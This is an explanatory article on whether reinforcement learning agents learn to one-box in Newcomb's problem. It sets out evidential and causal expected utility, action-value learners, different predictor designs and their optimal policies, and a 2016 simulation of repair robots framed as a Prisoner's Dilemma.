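# Do reinforcement learning agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem?

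## Newcomb's problem and reinforcement learning

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A predictor forecasts whether an agent will take one box or two, and fills one of the boxes according to that forecast before the agent chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about what a rational agent should do in it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have brought high rewards. Proofs and experiments can show what such a program does when it faces Newcomb's predictor thousands of times.

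*Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) asks the reader to imagine a being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including those of similar people in the same situation. The being sets out two boxes. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. The opaque box holds 1,000,000 dollars if the being expects the reader to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the reader to take both. The being fills the boxes before the reader chooses.

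| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Writers on the problem call the choice of the opaque box alone one-boxing, and the choice of both boxes two-boxing.

The case for two-boxing is that it dominates one-boxing, meaning that it turns out better in every possible state of the world. The million is either already in the opaque box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Two-boxing pays 1,000 dollars more in both cases, with 1,001,000 dollars instead of 1,000,000 if the million is there and 1,000 dollars instead of nothing if it is not.

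The case for one-boxing is an expected-utility argument based on the predictor's record. An agent that takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque one empty and leave with 1,000 dollars, while an agent that takes only the opaque box will almost certainly leave with a million. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a 1974 *Scientific American* column, Gardner printed Nozick's comments on readers' letters about the puzzle. Of the first 148 letter writers, 89 favoured one box, 37 favoured both, and the rest proposed some form of cheating or denied that the situation could arise.

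### Two readings of expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The disagreement is over which probability to use.

On the evidential reading, the weight is the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act. Let c be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that its forecast is right, and suppose that c is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. Then

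- one-boxing is worth c × 1,000,000;
- two-boxing is worth 1,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000,000.

One-boxing has the higher expected payoff once the predictor's accuracy, c, passes 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives the example of c = 0.9, where one-boxing is worth 900,000 dollars on average and two-boxing 101,000. Many of the *Scientific American* correspondents had found the same cutoff, and Nozick pointed out that it holds only if each further dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6, but Neal thinks many people would still take one.

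The threshold depends on the ratio of the two prizes. If the opaque box holds M or nothing and the transparent box holds K, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility when c > 1/2 + K/(2M). With M = 10 and K = 5, the threshold is 0.75.

On the causal reading, the agent holds the contents of the opaque box fixed while it compares its options. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is in the box. Since the act cannot change the contents, p is the same for both acts, and

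- one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000;
- two-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000.

Two-boxing now has the higher expected utility by 1,000 dollars for every value of p, regardless of the accuracy c, so expected utility agrees with dominance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Robert Stalnaker proposed this repair in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. He suggested replacing the probability of a one-box forecast given one-boxing with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to take one box, the forecast would have been one box." Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in bringing about what the agent wants, and held that only its usefulness is genuine expected utility.

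*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) expresses the difference between evidential and causal decision theory using two averages. Evidential decision theory picks the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a. Causal decision theory picks the act with the highest E(U(a)), the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent do a. The two averages differ when something other than the act influences both the act and the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, that is whatever the predictor learned about the agent beforehand.

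Nozick used an example to show why the evidential average can mislead. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene for a fatal disease, and the same gene inclines people to scholarship. The son mildly prefers an academic career to professional baseball, but he plays baseball because he reasons that becoming an academic would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the son's choice of career does not affect who his father is. He did not think the example alone settled Newcomb's problem, because anyone who offers a parallel case must also explain why one case seems clear and the other does not. One-boxers point out that people who one-box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem is unusual in that it rewards irrationality. They can also grant that an agent does well to develop a disposition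 to one-box before it meets the predictor, while holding that the act of one-boxing is still a mistake. This distinction between a disposition and an act closely resembles the one in reinforcement learning between a policy and the individual actions drawn from it.

Writers on learning do not always say which reading of expected utility they mean. Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, write "maximum expected utility solution" without specifying which. Their formula weights the outcomes of each act by the probability that the forecast matches that act, so they mean the evidential reading. On this reading, one-boxing maximizes expected utility when the predictor's accuracy is above the threshold, and two-boxing does when it is below.

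### How the learner works

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state, takes one of the actions available there, receives a reward, and moves to the next state. Its policy is the probability with which it chooses each action in each state. Newcomb's problem needs only one state, since the agent faces the same two boxes on every trial. This makes it a bandit problem, the term for a problem with a single state. Since the agent can only one-box or two-box, the probability of one-boxing, x, describes its whole policy.

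*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies action-value learners. An action-value learner is any algorithm that keeps a table of action values, which are estimates of the reward that follows each action, and has a rule for choosing actions based on those estimates.

In a one-state problem the learner can revise its table with a single rule. After taking action a and receiving reward r, it replaces Q(a), its estimate for that action, as follows:

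Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)).

The term in brackets is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of that error the learner corrects. In the small version of the problem, the opaque box contains either 10 or 0. If Q(one-boxing) is 4, α is 0.1, and the learner one-boxes and finds 10, its new estimate is 4 + 0.1 × (10 − 4) = 4.6. If it one-boxes again and finds the box empty, the estimate falls to 4.6 + 0.1 × (0 − 4.6) = 4.14. Q(two-boxing) doesn't change, because the learner updates only the value of the action it took. With a constant α, the estimate is a running average that gives recent rewards the most weight. If α is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, the estimate is the plain average of all the rewards from that action.

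When there are several states, the value of an action also depends on the state it leads to. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), therefore add to r an estimate of the next state's value, multiplied by a discount factor γ that gives later rewards less weight. Q-learning uses the highest action value in the next state, while SARSA uses the value of the action the learner takes there. In a one-state problem with γ = 0, the added term is zero and both algorithms reduce to the rule above. If γ is above zero, the term adds the same expected amount to the value of each action, so the ranking of the two actions does not change, provided that the current choice does not affect how the predictor fills later boxes.

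The learner still has to choose. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, a few unlucky trials could put it off a good action for ever, so it needs some way to keep exploring. Under the epsilon-greedy rule it takes the action with the highest value most of the time and the other action with a small probability ε. (Bell and colleagues define the rule in this way. Meyer and colleagues have the learner pick at random with probability ε, so that with two actions the lower-valued one comes up only half as often.) Under the softmax rule the probability of an action rises smoothly with its value:

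x = 1 / (1 + exp((Q(two-boxing) − Q(one-boxing)) / τ)).

The temperature τ sets how sharply a softmax learner responds to a difference in value. If Q(one-boxing) is 4.6 and Q(two-boxing) is 5, a softmax learner one-boxes with probability 0.40 at a temperature of 1 and with probability 0.02 at a temperature of 0.1. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 one-boxes with probability 0.1, and would do the same if the gap were ten times as wide. For a fixed ε, the epsilon-greedy learner has only two policies, x = ε and x = 1 − ε, and switches between them when the other action's estimate becomes higher, whereas a softmax learner can produce any mixture in between.

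Experimenters usually judge a reinforcement learning algorithm by the policy it converges to. *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control* (2022) treats convergence to a policy that maximises expected discounted reward as the primary test of correctness. This test usually assumes an environment that stays the same whatever policy the agent follows. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) points out that a predictor breaks this assumption when it fills its box based on the agent's policy.

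### One trial or many

In the philosophers' version of Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses only once. Neal stipulates that participants care only about the money from a single episode and have no motive to influence a predictor's later expectations of them, which probably means that nobody may take part twice. He adds that J. L. Mackie considered repeated play in 1977 and thought it contrary to the spirit of the puzzle. Neal's participants also know the rules before they begin, including the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy.

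An action-value learner has none of this knowledge. It starts with arbitrary numbers in its table and can learn the reward for one-boxing only by one-boxing many times. This repetition can change the problem. If the predictor studies earlier trials, one-boxing in one trial may make it more likely to fill the box in later ones, which gives even a causal decision theorist an ordinary reason to one-box. An experimenter who wants to keep the original conflict has to specify what the predictor bases its forecast on.

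Random choice causes a further difficulty. In Nozick's version, the being leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will let a random event decide. A learner that explores chooses randomly on every trial. Taken literally, Nozick's clause means the box would always be empty, and the learner could discover only that taking both boxes yields 5 and taking the opaque box alone yields 0. Neither Meyer and colleagues nor Bell and colleagues keep the clause.

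An action-value learner resembles an evidential agent because its Q(one-boxing) is an average over the trials on which it one-boxed, much like E(U | A = a). But this average is higher than the one for two-boxing only if the opaque box is full more often on those trials than on the trials where the learner took both boxes. That depends on how the predictor makes its forecast, which Nozick doesn't specify.

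### What it means to converge

A claim that a learner "comes to one-box" may be about its estimates, its policy or its action frequencies. The estimates converge if Q(one-boxing) and Q(two-boxing) each approach a fixed number. The policy converges if x approaches a fixed number. The action frequencies converge if the share of all trials so far on which the learner has one-boxed approaches a fixed number.

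The estimates can converge even if the policy does not. Suppose that both estimates approach 5, but which one is higher keeps changing as the gap between them shrinks. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 then keeps switching between x = 0.1 and x = 0.9, while a softmax learner with a fixed temperature and the same estimates would settle at x = 0.5. The policy can also settle while the estimates keep changing. Suppose that one action gives a reward of 6 or 10 at random and the other gives 0 or 4. With a constant learning rate, both estimates keep changing indefinitely. But once each estimate is within the range of its own action's rewards, the first is always higher, so an epsilon-greedy policy, which depends only on their order, stops changing.

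If the policy converges, the action frequencies converge with it, by the law of large numbers, but the frequencies can converge even when the policy does not. For example, if a learner mostly one-boxes on odd trials and mostly two-boxes on even ones, its frequency of one-boxing converges to one half, but its policy never converges. If the learner instead switches after stretches that double in length (one trial of one-boxing, two of two-boxing, four of one-boxing, and so on), the frequency doesn't converge either, and keeps swinging between about a third and about two thirds.

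An epsilon-greedy learner with ε fixed at 0.1 can never get beyond x = 0.9, so it cannot strictly converge to one-boxing, however high the payoff. Bell and colleagues normally let ε or the temperature shrink towards zero, so that the learner becomes "greedy in the limit", meaning that the probability that it takes an action with the highest value approaches 1. Their main results also require the learner to try every action infinitely often, since otherwise it might never correct a bad early estimate.

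In a 2016 simulation by Meyer and colleagues, action-value learners settled on the choice with the higher expected utility, which is one-boxing when the predictor is accurate enough. This appears to conflict with a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that learners in the same family cannot converge to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if they keep exploring.

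## Deciding what the predictor knows and finding the best policy

Nozick left open the rule for filling the opaque box, so an experimenter who simulates Newcomb's problem has to write one. Wolpert and Benford, in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009), trace the whole dispute to this gap. If the predictor's method fixes P(g | y), the probability of guess g given the agent's choice y, then the agent controls only P(y) and does best to one-box as long as the guesses are accurate enough. If the guess and the choice are instead statistically independent, so that the predictor sets P(g) and the agent sets P(y), two-boxing is better whatever P(g) is. Wolpert and Benford argue that these assumptions are incompatible and that each side of the debate relies on one of them.

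Neal objects that independence removes the problem's defining feature, because a predictor whose guesses are independent of the choices has no skill. He thinks a guess can be statistically related to a choice without being caused by it.

Wolpert and Benford's simple model contains only the guess and the choice. A reinforcement learning agent also has a policy, and the predictor may base its guess on that policy without knowing which action the agent will draw from it. The guess is then independent of the action for any fixed policy, but changing the policy affects both.

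### What the forecast depends on

A fixed-accuracy predictor's forecast matches the agent's action with probability c, whatever the agent's policy. The easiest way to program one is to draw the agent's action first, then set the forecast equal to that action with probability c and to the other action otherwise. This order gives the same distribution of rewards as forecasting first, because the agent sees the contents of the box only after it has chosen. Wolpert and Benford also find that the original puzzle does not change if the algorithm makes its prediction after the choice. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process, since the reward for each action depends only on c and chance. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action.

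A policy-reading predictor knows x, the agent's probability of one-boxing, but not the random draw that picks the action. Bell and colleagues introduced the term Newcomblike decision process for such an environment, where rewards or transitions depend on the policy as well as the action.

A past-choice predictor forecasts from the agent's earlier choices. It might copy the most recent one, or forecast one-boxing if most of the last hundred choices were one-boxing. If the agent has kept the same policy for a long time, those choices give a good estimate of x, so the predictor can do almost everything a policy reader can. If the policy is still changing, the forecast lags behind it.

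Most programs that "choose randomly" use a pseudorandom number generator, which computes a sequence of numbers from a starting number called the seed. A predictor that knows the policy and the seed can compute the action the agent will take. Its forecast is always right, so it is equivalent to a fixed-accuracy predictor with c = 1, even though it uses the policy.

Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, make the same distinction for AI agents in general. In their setup, a player can pay to simulate an opponent's robot before a game. Mixed-strategy simulation shows the player the robot's probabilities, while pure-strategy simulation shows which action the robot will take. If the robot plays rock-paper-scissors at random, the player gains nothing from learning that each action has a probability of one third, but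 can win every game by learning the action. Neal describes a human counterpart to the seed, in which a participant decides to take one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. The outcome is effectively random to the participant, but a predictor that could simulate their thoughts in detail might foresee it.

### Best policies in the running example

In the small version of the problem, one-boxing pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, while two-boxing pays 15 or 5. Bell and colleagues use these payoffs too.

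Against a fixed-accuracy predictor, the average rewards equal the evidential expected utilities:

- one-boxing: 10 × c + 0 × (1 − c) = 10c;
- two-boxing: 15 × (1 − c) + 5 × c = 15 − 10c.

One-boxing is better when 10c > 15 − 10c, which means c > 0.75. At c = 0.9 it earns 9 against 6 for two-boxing, and at c = 0.6 the figures are the other way round. An agent that one-boxes with probability x earns a weighted average of the two:

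x × 10c + (1 − x)(15 − 10c) = 15 − 10c + x(20c − 15).

This is linear in x, so mixing the actions never earns more than always taking the better one. The best policy is x = 1 if c is above 0.75 and x = 0 if c is below it. If c is exactly 0.75, every policy earns 7.5.

The perfect policy reader in Bell and colleagues' version fills the box with probability x. It could do so by running a copy of the agent once, with a fresh seed, and filling the box if the copy one-boxes. One-boxing then pays 10x on average and two-boxing pays 10x + 5, so the policy earns

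x × 10x + (1 − x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x.

The best policy is to always one-box (x = 1), which earns 10. But for any given x, two-boxing earns 5 more than one-boxing. The agent benefits from a high probability of one-boxing, even though it gives up 5 each time it one-boxes.

To make the policy reader imperfect, suppose that it reverses the copy's choice with probability 1 − c. It then fills the box if the copy one-boxes and it does not reverse the result, or if the copy two-boxes and it does. The probability of a full box is

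xc + (1 − x)(1 − c) = x(2c − 1) + (1 − c).

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* uses an equivalent formula for its predictor. Here c is the predictor's accuracy against an agent that does not randomise. At c = 1 the formula gives x, and at c = 0.5 it gives one half, so the policy has no influence on the box. The agent earns 10 whenever the box is full and a further 5 whenever it takes both boxes. Its average reward is therefore

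10[x(2c − 1) + (1 − c)] + 5(1 − x) = 15 − 10c + x(20c − 15).

The threshold is 0.75 again, because this is the same expression as for the fixed-accuracy predictor. With the same c, every policy earns the same average reward against both predictors. What differs is how much of that reward comes from each action. Take c = 1 and an agent that one-boxes half the time:

| Predictor (c = 1, x = 0.5) | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Policy earns |
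|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-accuracy | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Policy-reading | 5 on average | 10 on average | 7.5 |

An action-value learner therefore receives opposite evidence from the two predictors about which action is better.

The simplest past-choice predictor fills the box if the agent one-boxed on the previous trial. One-boxing reduces the agent's reward by 5 on this trial and adds 10 to the next. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should always one-box, which earns 10 per trial. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per trial, one-boxing is better when 10γ > 5, or γ > 0.5. An agent that maximizes only the current reward should two-box.

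### Beating the predictor by randomising

A policy reader does not have to fill the box with probability x. It could forecast whichever action is more likely, and fill the box whenever x is at least one half. The agent's average reward is then

- 10x + 15(1 − x) = 15 − 5x, if x is at least 1/2;
- 5(1 − x), if x is below 1/2.

Once x, the probability of one-boxing, reaches 1/2, the box is certain to be full, and raising x further costs the agent money. The best policy is therefore x = 1/2, which earns 12.5, while always one-boxing earns only 10. If the predictor requires a probability of at least 0.9 to fill the box, the best policy is x = 0.9, which earns 10.5. Always one-boxing is optimal against this type of predictor only if the required probability is 1.

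Kovařík and colleagues describe the same temptation in a game about trust. Alice can lend money to a robot that Bob has built. If she lends and the robot cooperates, both gain 20. If it defects, she loses 100 and Bob gains 100. Once Alice has learned the robot's probability of cooperating, p, she lends if 20p − 100(1 − p) is at least zero, which means p must be at least 5/6. Bob therefore does better with a robot that cooperates five times in six than with one that always cooperates. But Alice can foresee this, and reading the robot's policy would not earn her enough to cover the cost of reading it. In the only equilibrium, she refuses to deal with Bob. Newcomb's predictor has no money at stake, so it keeps playing even if the agent exploits its rule.

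Nozick's clause about random choice, which Gardner's column repeats, blocks this strategy because the predictor leaves the box empty for any agent that randomises. In the small version of the problem, every policy strictly between 0 and 1 earns 5(1 − x), and the best policy is x = 1, which earns 10. An agent that one-boxes 99 per cent of the time earns an average of only 0.05, so the reward jumps at x = 1. Neal considers the ban unmotivated. He compares it to a rule that leaves the box empty if the participant uses logarithms while thinking, and notes that people commonly randomise when they play games.

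Neal also shows that randomisation can make a policy reader look like a fixed-accuracy predictor. Suppose half the participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart. It fills the box for everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. In the pooled results, the forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time for both one-boxers and two-boxers. With the payoffs of the running example, the pooled one-boxers average 8 and the two-boxers 7. But participants who know they are in the first group also know that their box is full and that two-boxing will yield 15 instead of 10. A single learner with x = 0.8 would face those same rewards on every trial, so an overall accuracy of 0.8 does not show which kind of predictor is involved.

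A predictor that uses past choices can have the same weakness. If it fills the box whenever at least half of all earlier choices were one-boxing, an agent can alternate between one-boxing and two-boxing, starting with one-boxing. The box is then full from the second trial on, and the agent averages 12.5 in the long run without choosing randomly.

In other problems, randomising is the only way to avoid the worst outcome. In Death in Damascus, a problem by Gibbard and Harper, an agent must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo. Death has already decided to go tomorrow to the city where he predicts the agent will be. Bell and colleagues assign a reward of 10 for escaping and 0 for meeting Death. If the agent stays with probability d and Death chooses Damascus with the same probability, the agent escapes with probability 2d(1 − d). Its average reward is 20d(1 − d), which peaks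 at 5 when d = 1/2, while both deterministic policies earn nothing. *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) likewise finds that evidential decision theory recommends tossing a fair coin that Death cannot predict. The coin would be useless if Death knew how it would land. So in this problem, unlike in the running example, the average reward of the same policy depends on whether the predictor has the seed.

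### The case for a policy-reading predictor

Bell and colleagues acknowledge that in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. They consider a predictor that reads the agent's policy more realistic for AI, because an AI system can choose at least pseudorandomly, and someone who has its source code can work out the probability of each choice. Kovařík and colleagues also argue that AI agents are predictable because their source code determines their behaviour, though an agent may have a source of randomness that the other side cannot predict.

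This argument requires the predictor not to know the random draw. If an agent uses an ordinary pseudorandom generator and the predictor has the seed as well as the code, it can forecast the action itself. True physical randomness would prevent that, but the predictor could still know the agent's probabilities. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, replying to a commenter who thought that quantum randomness resolved the puzzle. He said the paradox would still arise because the predictor only has to calculate the probabilities of the agent's choices. According to Neal, Aaronson later proposed filling the box with a probability equal to the agent's probability x of one-boxing, as Bell and colleagues do. Neal points out that such a predictor can be right as little as half the time. Its forecast matches the action with probability x² + (1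 − x)², which is 1 for a deterministic agent and 0.5 at x = 0.5.

People can also respond to a policy without reading any code. In an example from Bell and colleagues, a company tests its self-driving cars by having each car choose at random every day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers do not know which style a car is using and treat it the same either way, so the test may favour careful driving. Once many of the cars are on the road and drivers know that they rarely take risks, drivers may cut in front of them more often, making journeys longer than the test suggested. Some drivers will have learned this from earlier encounters, so they are strictly past-choice predictors. But one car's behaviour today has little effect on what drivers expect of the whole fleet, so for any one car they act much like policy readers.

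Even with the source code, a predictor may be unable to extract the agent's exact probabilities. Bell and colleagues observe that it can always estimate them by sampling, and that the rewards then vary continuously with the policy. This continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. Without it, there may not be one. For example, if a predictor fills the box only when the probability of one-boxing is strictly greater than one half, a probability of 0.51 earns 12.45 and 0.501 earns 12.495, and the agent can always do slightly better by moving closer to one half without reaching it.

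Continuity does not guarantee that the best policy is to one-box every time. Neal shows that randomising can be best for a participant when the predictor relies on several unreliable simulations. Something similar happens in the running example if the predictor samples the agent's policy three times and goes with the majority. It then fills the box with probability 3x² − 2x³, and the agent earns

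10(3x² − 2x³) + 5(1 − x).

The maximum is at about x = 0.91, where the agent earns 10.22. The agent gains 5 each time it two-boxes, and if it does so only occasionally, it loses less than that because two-boxing is unlikely to turn up twice in three samples. With 101 samples, the best x falls to about 0.62 and the agent earns about 11.8. More samples let the predictor estimate x more precisely, but if it uses the estimate only to pick the more likely action, the agent also benefits from two-boxing more often.

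The table lists the best policy against each predictor and the average reward it earns per trial, with no discounting.

| Predictor | Best policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-accuracy, c above 0.75 | x = 1 | 10c |
| Fixed-accuracy, c below 0.75 | x = 0 | 15 − 10c |
| Knows the policy and the seed (fixed-accuracy, c = 1) | x = 1 | 10 |
| Policy-reading, fills the box with probability x | x = 1 | 10 |
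| Policy-reading, imperfect, c above 0.75 | x = 1 | 10c |
| Policy-reading, imperfect, c below 0.75 | x = 0 | 15 − 10c |
| Policy-reading, majority of three samples | x ≈ 0.91 | 10.22 |
| Policy-reading, fills the box if x is at least 1/2 | x = 1/2 | 12.5 |
| Policy-reading, leaves the box empty if the agent randomises | x = 1 | 10 |
| Past-choice, copies the previous choice | x = 1 | 10 |
| Past-choice, fills the box if at least half of all earlier choices were one-boxing | alternate | 12.5 |

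## Running learners against predictors that respond to actions

The easiest predictors to test a learner against respond to its actions rather than to the policy behind them. These are the fixed-accuracy predictor, which responds to the current action, and the past-choice predictor, which responds to earlier ones. Standard reinforcement learning theory already implies what a learner should do against both.

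Meyer and colleagues' 2016 simulation appears to be the first of a reinforcement learner in Newcomb's problem. They gave the predictor a fixed accuracy and presented the problem as a story about robots that repair oil wells on the sea floor.

### The repair problem

Two underwater wells start leaking at the same time, and two maintenance robots are nearby. Each robot can repair one leak at some risk to itself. The robots can locate the leaks and each other by sonar, but they cannot agree on a plan because radio waves do not travel far through water. If both make a repair, there is no spill, and each loses 2,000 from the work and minor damage. If only one makes a repair, complications from the other leak damage that robot badly and it loses 4,000, while the idle robot loses 1,000 for the leak it ignored. If neither makes a repair, there is a larger spill and each loses 3,000.

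These costs form a Prisoner's Dilemma because each robot saves 1,000 by not repairing (defecting), whatever the other does, yet each loses 3,000 if both defect and only 2,000 if both repair (cooperate). Meyer and colleagues also check that two robots that meet repeatedly do better by always repairing together (−2,000 each) than by taking turns staying idle, which would give each the average of −1,000 and −4,000.

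Adding 4,000 to each payoff and dividing by 200 gives the payoffs of the running example, which Bell and colleagues also use.

| This robot | The other party | Payoff | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Repairs | −2,000 | 10 (one box, full) |
| Repairs | Does not | −4,000 | 0 (one box, empty) |
| Does not | Repairs | −1,000 | 15 (two boxes, full) |
| Does not | Does not | −3,000 | 5 (two boxes, empty) |

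Repairing therefore corresponds to one-boxing, and the other party's repair corresponds to a full opaque box.

### Lewis's reduction

Meyer and colleagues justify the step from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Newcomb's problem with an argument by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, rewrote the dilemma with Nozick's sums of money. Each of two prisoners may take a transparent box with 1,000 dollars in it. If a prisoner declines, he gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner receives a million. From one prisoner's point of view:

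1. He can take or leave a thousand dollars.
2. He may also receive a million, and nothing he does now affects whether he receives it.
3. He receives the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

Newcomb's problem differs only in the third point, since the agent receives the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave his thousand.

Lewis removes this difference by relaxing what counts as a prediction. It need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to form a belief about the agent either. The million only has to depend on some process whose outcome could serve as a forecast. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of his situation and see what the replica does. Even a poor replica has some predictive power, and the most readily available one is another person in the same predicament, such as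 the other prisoner.

The replica does not have to be very reliable. Let a be the agent's probability that the process forecasts correctly if he leaves the thousand, and b the same probability if he takes it. If the million is worth M and the thousand K, leaving the thousand has an evidential expected utility of aM, and taking it has K + (1 − b)M. Leaving it is better when

(a + b)/2 > (1 + K/M)/2.

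When a and b are equal, this is the threshold already given for the accuracy c, which is 0.5005 with Nozick's sums. Lewis's version also covers cases where a and b differ, because only their average has to exceed the threshold. In the running example, a predictor that is right about 95 per cent of one-boxers but only 60 per cent of two-boxers has an average of 0.775, just above the threshold of 0.75. One-boxing earns 9.5 and two-boxing earns 9.

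For the robot, K is the 1,000 it saves by staying idle, and M is the 2,000 it gains if the other party makes a repair, so its threshold is also 0.75. The reduction works because both amounts are constant, so staying idle saves 1,000 whatever the other party does.

That is no longer true in the version with a human. Meyer and colleagues replace the second robot with a maintenance worker in a one-person submarine, and set the payoff at −1,000,000 if the worker attempts a repair alone and has an accident. Staying out gives the worker 1,000 more than repairing if the robot does its part, and 997,000 more if it does not. If the two acts match with probability p, the worker's expected payoff is 1,000,000p − 999,000 higher from repairing than from staying out, so repairing is better only if p is above 0.999. The robot's threshold stays at 0.75. Meyer and colleagues prefer the Newcomb formulation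 for such lopsided cases because it gives each party a separate problem with its own payoffs and probability.

Other philosophers have disputed the reduction. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, holds that only some Prisoner's Dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems, and that only some versions of Newcomb's problem are Prisoner's Dilemmas. In those versions the predictor, like the agent, prefers a correct prediction of one box to a correct prediction of two. Woodward, in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, rejects the reduction altogether. Neal thinks the Prisoner's Dilemma is closer to his own "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem, in which he considers the causal answer correct.

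The dispute matters for a simulation mainly because it raises the question of why the two parties' acts should match. Two robots with identical software might nearly always act alike. A robot and a person in a submarine have much less in common, and the story includes no mechanism that would make their acts agree 90 per cent of the time.

### What the learners did

Meyer and colleagues ran the Newcomb version with the robot's payoffs and varied p from one experiment to the next. They compared five agents:

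- a SARSA learner with a learning rate α of 0.1, a discount factor γ of 0.9 and an exploration rate ε of 0.1;
- a learner that used the plain average of the payoffs it had received from each action;
- an agent that calculated the expected utilities for comparison;
- an agent that always made the repair;
- an agent that never did.

Each run lasted 10,000 trials, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The learners had no information about p or the structure of the problem.

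The formulas in the paper give these expected payoffs:

- repair: −2,000p − 4,000(1 − p) = −4,000 + 2,000p;
- no repair: −1,000(1 − p) − 3,000p = −1,000 − 2,000p.

The difference in favour of repairing is 4,000p − 3,000, so the payoffs of the two fixed agents, which are linear in p, are equal at p = 0.75. An agent that always knew the better action would earn −1,000 at p = 0, where the other party always does the opposite of what the robot does. Its payoff would fall to −2,500 at p = 0.75 and then rise to −2,000 at p = 1.

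The SARSA learner followed this pattern. It chose no repair when p was close to zero and repair when p was very high, and it appeared to choose at random when p was about 0.75. The averaging learner did the same but came closer to the expected-utility calculation.

Meyer and colleagues write that the learner "always" chose the better action at the extremes. With ε fixed at 0.1, this can be true only of the action it ranked highest, because exploration makes it take the other action on 5 per cent of trials. It can therefore make the repair on at most 95 per cent of trials. At p = 0.9, exploration lowers the average payoff from −2,200 to −2,230.

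### Why the choice blurs near the threshold

The random choices around 0.75 depend on how large the difference in payoff between the two actions is compared with the random error in the learner's estimates. Meyer and colleagues attribute these choices to the learner not perceiving the other party's behaviour as consistent there, but inconsistency cannot be the whole reason. The other party is least consistent at p = 0.5, where a match is as likely as a mismatch, yet the averaging learner should easily find there that choosing no repair is better by 1,000.

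At p = 0.75, both actions and any mixture of them earn −2,500 on average, so there is nothing to learn. Close to 0.75, one action is better, but a learner with a constant learning rate has difficulty learning which. With α = 0.1 and no discounting, the latest reward has a weight of one tenth in the estimate, however many trials came before. A mismatch instead of a match changes the reward by 2,000 and therefore the estimate by 200. At p = 0.8, the true difference between the actions is also 200, so one unlucky trial can be enough to reverse the order of their estimates.

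Each action has two possible payoffs 2,000 apart, so the standard deviation (typical random variation) of a single payoff is 2,000√(p(1 − p)), or 866 at p = 0.75. For an estimate with a constant learning rate α and no discounting, the standard deviation settles at √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single payoff and does not shrink as the learner gains experience. With α = 0.1, this is 0.23 times 866, or about 199.

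The discount factor adds more noise. In a one-state problem, SARSA's update is

Q(a) becomes Q(a) + α(r + γQ(a′) − Q(a)),

where a′ is the next action. If the learner keeps repeating the same action, a′ equals a and the term in brackets becomes r − (1 − γ)Q(a). With γ = 0.9, each update then corrects only 1 per cent of an error in the estimate instead of 10 per cent, but a tenth of the random variation in each reward still enters. The standard deviation of the estimate rises to about 0.71 times that of a single payoff. The other action's estimate cannot follow these swings, because the learner updates it only when it explores, about once in 20 trials.

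| p | Repair, on average | No repair, on average | Difference | Typical error of SARSA's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −3,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 | 709 |
| 0.7 | −2,600 | −2,400 | −200 | 650 |
| 0.75 | −2,500 | −2,500 | 0 | 614 |
| 0.8 | −2,400 | −2,600 | 200 | 567 |
| 0.9 | −2,200 | −2,800 | 600 | 425 |

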